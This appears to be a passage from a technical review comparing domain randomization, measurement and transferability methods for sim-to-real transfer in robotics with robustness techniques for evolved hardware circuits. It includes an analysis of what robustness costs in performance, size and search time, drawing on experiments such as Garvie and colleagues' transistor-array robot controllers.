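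*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared wider ranges with better measurements. The task was to control a pendulum, and a second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real one. The true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5, while the starting guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative costs, so values closer to zero are better.

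| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the starting guess | −771 |
| Across the full range, 0.3 to 3.0 for both values | −749 |
| At an estimate from 5 measured trials | about −420 |
| At an estimate from 10 measured trials | −344 |
| At an estimate from 50 measured trials | −337 |

Using ten measured trials closed 98% of the gap between the first and last rows, while randomizing over the full range closed only 5%, even though that range included the true values. Once any measurements were available, adding randomization around the estimate made the results worse.

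This experiment favoured measurement because it had only two unknowns, and the simulator could reproduce the target exactly once they were right. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful for real robots, which also have loose gears, delays and contact forces that no choice of mass and length can represent. They gave every policy the same amount of training, which may have been too little for the widest ranges, and they do not mention giving the policies a memory.

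Several methods use real data to choose the distribution. SimOpt adjusts it after trials on the robot, and DROPO fits it to a small set of recordings. Another approach is to train on real and simulated examples together. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes an experiment in which this raised average success across six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

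### When randomization should transfer in theory

Chen and Hu treat a simulator as a family of possible worlds that differ in unknown physical parameters such as friction. They derive limits on how much worse a policy trained with domain randomization can perform in the real world than the best possible policy. They also prove that, under mild conditions, transfer can succeed without any real-world training data. The result does not cover effects missing from every world in the family.

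Choosing a distribution becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that the chance of drawing a simulator close to reality falls exponentially with that number. If each of Peng's 95 parameters had to land in the correct half of its range, only one draw in about 4 × 10²⁸ would succeed. A million episodes would almost certainly not include such a draw, yet the policy worked. It must have needed a close match in only a few parameters, or learned behaviour that also worked for values between those drawn.

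The same paper notes that adversarial training, which prepares a policy for the worst simulator in the family, does not depend on how likely each simulator is. Adversarial training corresponds to worst-case fitness in a circuit search. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds for domain randomization assume a finite set of actions, so they leave out most robot controllers, which can vary their commands continuously.

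### Learning where the simulator is right

The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux does not require choosing randomization ranges. It assumes that a simulator is accurate for some behaviours and inaccurate for others, and it uses a few hardware tests to learn which. Like mixtrinsic evolution, it rewards candidates that behave similarly in simulation and on hardware, but it predicts this similarity for most candidates instead of measuring it.

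*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) demonstrated the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. Fitness was the distance walked in ten seconds. When evolution used only the simulator, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot. Many of them relied on foot contacts that the simulator modelled badly.

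To see where the simulator went wrong, the group tested 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. Some gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so good portable solutions existed, but the search had missed them because other gaits scored higher in simulation.

The new search scored each gait on its simulated distance and its predicted transferability, meaning how closely its real movement should match the simulation. Every 20 generations, the group ran the most unusual gait in the population on the robot and measured the mismatch. They predicted the transferability of other gaits by averaging these measurements, giving more weight to tested gaits that behaved similarly in simulation. At the end, they chose the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those whose predicted transferability was high enough.

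The search used about 8,000 tests in simulation and only about ten on the robot. With the gaits it found, the robot walked about as far in reality as in simulation, and farther in reality than with gaits from any other method in the comparison. One of those methods evolved gaits directly on the robot, using 20 real tests.

Mouret and colleagues criticize Jakobi's method for not explaining how to decide what needs noise and how much, a decision that is especially difficult for legged robots. Their own method instead needs a measure of similarity, and the best measure depends on the task. The experiment was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. Ten tests would reveal much less about a circuit with an 1,800-bit genotype.

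Circuits, however, often take longer to simulate than to test on a chip. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's bell-curve experiment, a search took seconds on the chip and 20 minutes in simulation. In that case, it would make sense to test every circuit on the chip, simulate a few, and learn to predict which of the others would behave the same way in simulation.

The approach could also reduce the time needed to test circuits under many operating conditions. Mouret and colleagues suggest treating a test in a few contexts as the simulator and a test in many contexts as reality. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, pursues this idea for robots. In the 100-generation iCE40 search, testing one circuit in all 128 combinations every 20 generations would add only about 37 minutes to the 4.9 hours of loading. The search would then need some easily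 measured feature, such as unsteady output, that predicts which circuits will fail under other conditions.

### Robots and chips compared

The table compares the two robot methods with the hardware methods. The resources listed for each test are typical of the experiments, and a search needs many such tests.

| Method | What varies | Physical tests | Assumption about unseen conditions | Cost of one test | Adapts in use |
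|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several chips and temperatures | Chip, temperature, voltage, load | Yes | They resemble the tested ones | Seconds, plus equipment for each condition | No |
| Mixtrinsic evolution | Simulator or chip | Some | They preserve the effects that chip and simulator share | Short on the chip, much longer in SPICE | No |
| Simulated process variation | Transistor parameters | No | The model has the right spread | Up to minutes per draw | No |
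| Digital building blocks | Logical inputs | Optional | Signals still settle in time | Microseconds to milliseconds | No, and rarely needs to |
| Noise and faults | Signals, gates, memory bits | Sometimes | Real disturbances resemble the injected ones | One ordinary test per draw or fault | No |
| Re-evolution | Nothing within one search | Yes | None, since it searches again in each new condition | Often milliseconds | Yes, after a new search |
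| Calibration of each chip | Nothing within one search | Yes | They stay within the margin left | About a millisecond for clock delays | Only if someone repeats it |
| Domain randomization | Physics, delays, images | Usually only at the end | Reality resembles the random draws | About 3 core-seconds in Peng's experiment | Yes, if the policy has memory |
| Transferability approach | Behaviour of each candidate | About ten | Similar behaviours transfer equally well | 10 seconds on the robot | No |

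Testing on a few real chips and training in many simulations both expose a candidate to variation, but the first is limited mainly by sampling error and the second by errors in the model. Suppose a circuit works on 90% of all chips. An estimate from five randomly chosen chips has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, while an estimate from 10,000 simulated chips has a standard error of 0.3 points, plus any error from the model. The simulation gives the better estimate if the model is off by 5 points, but the five chips do if it is off by 20. With 50 real chips, the standard error falls to about 4 points, so the model would have to be accurate to within about 4 points for the simulation to do as well.

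A roboticist with one robot randomizes its friction because the true value is unknown, so measuring the friction removes most of the need to randomize it. A manufacturer's random draws represent real differences between chips, and measuring one chip more precisely does not help a single configuration work on the others. Rizvi and Tomar's advice to measure before randomizing therefore applies most directly to calibration, where each chip gets its own settings.

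If a configuration has to work on every chip, the useful measurement is how much speed varies across many chips. The four iCE40 boards that Whitley and colleagues measured differed in speed by about 6%. A simulator that varied speed by 50% either way would cover a range about 17 times as wide, and might reject good circuits because they fail at speeds no manufactured chip has. Four boards are too few to set the range exactly, but their measurements show that 50% either way is far too wide.

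Domain randomization also requires a simulator that at least roughly models what the controller relies on. PSpice simulations never reproduced the behavior of Thompson's original tone discriminator, so domain randomization would have been little use there. Testing on five real chips automatically includes the physics missing from the simulation.

With Jakobi's method, an engineer can use even a poor simulator. The engineer could treat every component delay as an implementation aspect and change it drastically from trial to trial. If the base set included a steady clock, a successful tone discriminator would probably have to use it, as Thompson and Layzell's did.

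## What robustness costs in performance and size

A circuit that has to work in every operating condition may do worse in the usual one than a circuit that only has to work there. The price of robustness is the difference between their scores at nominal conditions, meaning the typical chip, temperature and supply voltage that a designer has in mind. To define it exactly, let F(g, c₀) be the score of genotype g at nominal conditions, and call a circuit robust if it scores at least r in every condition in the operational envelope. Then

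price of robustness = highest F(g, c₀) of any circuit − highest F(g, c₀) of any robust circuit

Suppose the best circuit at nominal conditions scores 0.98 but fails when hot, while the best robust circuit scores 0.93 there. Requiring robustness then lowers the best nominal score by 0.05. This loss cannot be negative, because the robust circuits are also candidates for the best nominal score. Adding conditions to the envelope can only increase the loss or leave it unchanged, because each new condition can only disqualify circuits.

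### Why a measured price can be negative

A real search rarely finds the best possible circuit. Suppose that an ordinary search ends a distance a below the highest nominal score, and a search for robust circuits ends a distance b below the highest robust one. An experimenter who compares the two results then measures

measured price = true price + b − a

Suppose the ordinary search in the example gets stuck at 0.90, so a is 0.08, and the search for robust circuits reaches 0.92, so b is 0.01. The measured performance loss is then 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.02, so the robust circuit looks better even at nominal conditions.

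This can happen when the robustness requirement makes the search easier. Digital building blocks exclude a huge number of useless circuits, and random disturbances in the fitness test can smooth out abrupt jumps in fitness.

Even researchers who want evolution to use the physics of the chip restrict their searches. Whitley and colleagues had 96 logic blocks with 864 configuration bits each, which would have made a genotype of 82,944 bits. To keep the search manageable, they let each block connect only to its eight nearest neighbours, take inputs from at most two of them and perform a single logic function. The best circuit in the full search space must be at least as good as the best in the restricted one, but a search of 5,000 candidates is unlikely to find it.

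### Costs in speed, area and search time

Many digital circuits can be made robust without losing fitness, but they become slower and larger. A correct full adder scores 16 out of 16 wherever its signals have time to settle, and no fragile adder can score more. Running Sekanina's array at 50 MHz instead of its maximum of 77.4 MHz leaves time for slower gates but reduces speed by 35%. Each of the array's logic elements takes up about 27 lookup tables.

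Designers can often make a circuit more robust by adding components, so a fair comparison of two circuits either gives them the same area and compares their scores, or requires the same score and compares their areas. Robustness can also increase power consumption, search time and the time needed to test each finished chip, and no single number covers all these effects.

A designer can make a circuit fault-tolerant by using more chip area or by running a longer evolutionary search. Thompson describes redundancy as the conventional method, and proposes making fault tolerance part of the evolutionary task. Three copies of a circuit and a voter take up more than three times the area on every chip. Testing Thompson's robot controllers with all 32 memory faults would have lengthened each generation from 45 minutes to about a day. A manufacturer pays for the longer search only once, so its cost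 per chip falls as production grows.

### How much freedom to give evolution

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, argue that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution can reach some of those they miss. They regard both claims as established, but call it a good working hypothesis that evolution can in practice find unconventional circuits that are in some sense better.

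Some of the evidence comes from the robot that avoided walls using two sonars. An engineer would normally give it timers to measure the echoes, a clocked controller and further circuits to produce the motor pulses. The evolved controller needed only 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops, excluding the clock generator. When Thompson and colleagues forced all of its signals to follow the clock, all three runs failed. With no clocked signals, three runs produced recognisable wall-avoiders, but they performed much worse than those produced when which signals were clocked was also left to evolve.

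These runs suggest that the clock rule was a handicap for such a small circuit, but they do not measure how robustness affects performance or size, because none required the controller to work on another chip or at another temperature. Three failures are also weak evidence, since a method that succeeds 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases.

The same paper describes an evolved circuit that depended on the particular delays of its gates. Each of 100 simulated logic gates had a random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and the goal was to evolve connections that made them oscillate at 1 kHz. After 40 generations, the best network produced regular spikes at about 4 kHz, roughly 4,500 times slower than the best circuit in the first generation. It combined spike trains of slightly different frequencies to produce a much slower beat. With new random delays, the circuit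 performed no better than a random one.

An engineer could reach a similar frequency with a ring of three gates followed by 14 flip-flops, each of which halves the frequency. At about seven gates per flip-flop, this circuit would need roughly 100 gates, compared with 68 in the evolved network. New gate delays could make the conventional circuit run at 0.6 to 3 times its nominal frequency, but it would still oscillate. By this rough estimate, avoiding complete failure would require about 30 more gates.

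Thompson and colleagues accept that a circuit needs some tolerance of temperature, ageing and differences between chips, and that this limits how far it can exploit the hardware. But they expect that a tolerant circuit could still exploit the hardware much more than a conventional design does. A human designer has to simplify the behaviour of each component before combining many of them, whereas evolution can test the combination directly. Evolution may not use that freedom, however. The robust tone discriminator that Thompson and Layzell evolved with a clock available turned out to be digital.

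Supporters of the digital abstraction value it because it lets them build large circuits from predictable blocks and analyse the logic separately from the timing. Analysis matters because a fitness test usually lasts only seconds, while a circuit with unclocked feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, even if nothing around it has changed. A short test would miss this, so an engineer needs to understand the circuit well enough to rule it out. The original tone discriminator remained partly unexplained even after a long analysis.

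The mixtrinsic method from Stoica's group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory falls between these two. It rejects circuits that rely on effects missing from the simulator but still allows unconventional designs, such as the six-transistor NAND/NOR gate, which worked both in simulation and in silicon. A good transistor model also covers conventional digital circuits, so a perfect search within the model would find circuits that perform at least as well as those designed under digital rules.

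Whitley and colleagues consider it wasteful to ignore the imperfections of individual chips. By their measurements, if all four boards had to run the hand-made oscillator at the speed of the slowest, the fastest would lose 5.5% of its speed and the average loss would be 2.2%. Exploiting differences within a chip may gain more speed, since adjusting clock delays made some AIST test chips up to 25% faster.

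### Controllers that work in two places on one chip

*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) reports a University of Sussex experiment that comes close to directly measuring what is lost in exchange for robustness. The experiment used the Heidelberg transistor array to control a wheeled robot 13 cm across. Each of the array's 256 cells works as a transistor of adjustable width and length, and a 6,144-bit genotype sets these dimensions and the wiring. During evolution, the real chip controlled a simulated robot.

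The robot had to drive fast and straight without hitting anything. At each time step, a controller earned

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the combined speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the strongest reading from the robot's proximity sensors. The search used a population of 30 and normally gave each controller six trials. It ranked the trial scores from best (f₁) to worst (f_N) and combined them as

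F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ i fᵢ

where i is now the rank of the trial. With six trials, the worst contributes 29% of the weight and the best only 5%. This is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. It would rank a circuit that scores 0.78 on all five chips above one that scores 0.95 on four and 0.20 on the fifth, because the second circuit's combined score is 0.70.

Garvie and colleagues evolved robot controllers using only the top half of the array. All ten runs succeeded there, but every controller failed in the bottom half. In the run they describe in detail, the robot drove laps of the arena with the controller in the top half but spun around with it in the bottom half. Evolved robot controllers can therefore depend on particular components, as oscillators and tone discriminators do.

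They then repeated the ten runs, but placed the controller in the top or bottom half of the array at random for each trial. All ten runs now produced controllers that worked in both halves. These controllers still occupied only half the array at a time, so the requirement did not increase the area available to them, nor did it add trials to the fitness test.

The example run with one half took about 300 generations, and the one with both halves took about 500. This difference could easily be chance, because single runs vary so much. For the same task on the full array, ten runs averaged 261 generations, with a standard deviation of about 160, and another ten averaged 617.

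The effect on performance is unknown because Garvie and colleagues do not give fitness scores for either set of half-array controllers. Both sets worked, so the requirement did not prevent success, but one set could have driven somewhat faster than the other. The experiment used only one chip, and the controllers were tested in both halves of that chip during evolution. Garvie and colleagues say the result strongly suggests that the method would also work across chips, but they had no second chip to test.

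Controllers evolved on the full array lost some fitness when moved from the simulated robot to the real one. The example obstacle avoider kept 95.1% of its simulated fitness. A controller that also used a camera to find a target kept 96.3%, and one that found the target among obstacles kept 93.1%. These losses come from differences between the real and simulated robot, such as an uneven floor. Both cases used the same chip, so the figures don't measure the performance lost in working on a different one.

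### How easily different media evolve

Garvie and colleagues also ran the obstacle-avoidance task on other kinds of controller, with ten runs for each and a limit of 12,000 generations. A run succeeded when one high-scoring controller stayed the best in the population through 30 generations of retesting.

| Medium | Successful runs | Average generations to success |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor array | 10 of 10 | 617 |
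| The same array with its transistors bypassed, leaving only wiring | 0 of 10 | None succeeded |
| Simulated array of simple threshold units | 0 of 10 | None succeeded |
| Simulated array of units that respond gradually over time | 5 of 10 | 4,056, counting successful runs only |
| Simulated neural network with memory and fixed wiring | 10 of 10 | 1,806 |

A good obstacle avoider scored about 500. In a typical run with the transistors bypassed, the score stayed near 60 and the robot drove straight until it crashed. The threshold units either passed on a signal or output zero, and had no internal state. Their failure is not evidence against digital design in general, because a clocked digital circuit can store information in flip-flops.

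The neural network is a more useful comparison. It exists only as a calculation, so it should behave the same on any computer that runs it correctly. It met the same standard of success as the transistor array in all ten runs but took about three times as many generations, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). For this task, an engineer could therefore avoid depending on a particular chip and still meet that standard. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the network needs a processor to run it and its wiring was chosen to suit the task.

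Restricting what the search can vary could also slow it down. When Garvie and colleagues fixed the width of every transistor at a middle value, all ten runs still succeeded, but they took significantly longer than runs in which width could vary. Fixing the length had no significant effect. Fixing both restricted the search further, but took less time on average than fixing width alone.

Garvie and colleagues attribute this to the size of the steps that mutation can take. The chip offers 16 widths but only five lengths, and changing the width often has a gradual effect, while changing the length usually has a large one. Fixing the width therefore removes many of the small steps that help evolution improve a circuit, an effect that the number of excluded circuits alone doesn't capture.

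Testing for robustness can also make the search more stable. The group evolved circuits to distinguish the spoken words "Charge" and "Move". Some configurations improved as the tests continued, probably because charge built up on the chip. They spread through the population until a new variant discharged the chip and fitness suddenly fell. The group stopped this by loading random configurations between tests, so that circuits had to work whatever had been on the chip before. Every circuit evolved afterwards kept its fitness in long tests, but the group does not compare final scores with and without this precaution.

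### What a simpler circuit loses

The Sussex group also made the full-array obstacle avoider easier to understand by simplifying it in a SPICE simulation. They removed cells one at a time, restoring any whose removal changed the outputs too much, until 167 cells remained. They then found that they could hold every remaining transistor fully on or fully off, which reduced the controller to a network of ten resistors.

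Holding the transistors the same way on the real chip produced a controller that still avoided obstacles but scored significantly lower. With no obstacle in range, the controller's outputs to the two motors rose from 0.77 and 0.72 volts to 1.37 and 1.41 volts. Since 0 volts means full speed ahead and 2.5 volts means stop, the robot's speed fell by about 37%. The robot's slight left turn, which had given it a short route around the central obstacle, also became a slight right turn.

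The controller that found a target among obstacles lost more performance. With all but four of its transistors fixed on or off, it failed when it started in one quarter of the arena. A version made entirely of resistors succeeded only from the easiest starting positions.

These losses came from simplifying a finished circuit. A circuit evolved under the same restriction from the start might perform better, because evolution could adjust the rest of the design to compensate. Garvie and colleagues do not report whether the simplified avoider depended less on its position on the chip, so the lost speed cannot be attributed to greater robustness.

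### Closer estimates and a matched experiment

Some other studies each quantify one drawback of robustness. The microprocessor built from less sensitive cells took up 7% more area, the safety margin on calibrated chips reduced clock speed by 4.5%, and the noisiest of Miller and Hartmann's multiplier searches needed about 225 times as much testing.

Neither Thompson's five-chip search nor Keymeulen's comparison of stored populations with injected faults isolates how requiring robustness affects performance and size, because neither used the same search effort for circuits with and without that requirement.

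Researchers could use the Sussex apparatus for a matched comparison by running ten searches with trials in the top half only and ten with trials in both halves, all for the same number of generations. They could then score all 20 final controllers in new trials in the top half. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Twenty runs would probably be enough to detect a loss of 10%, but measuring a loss of 2% would take many more.
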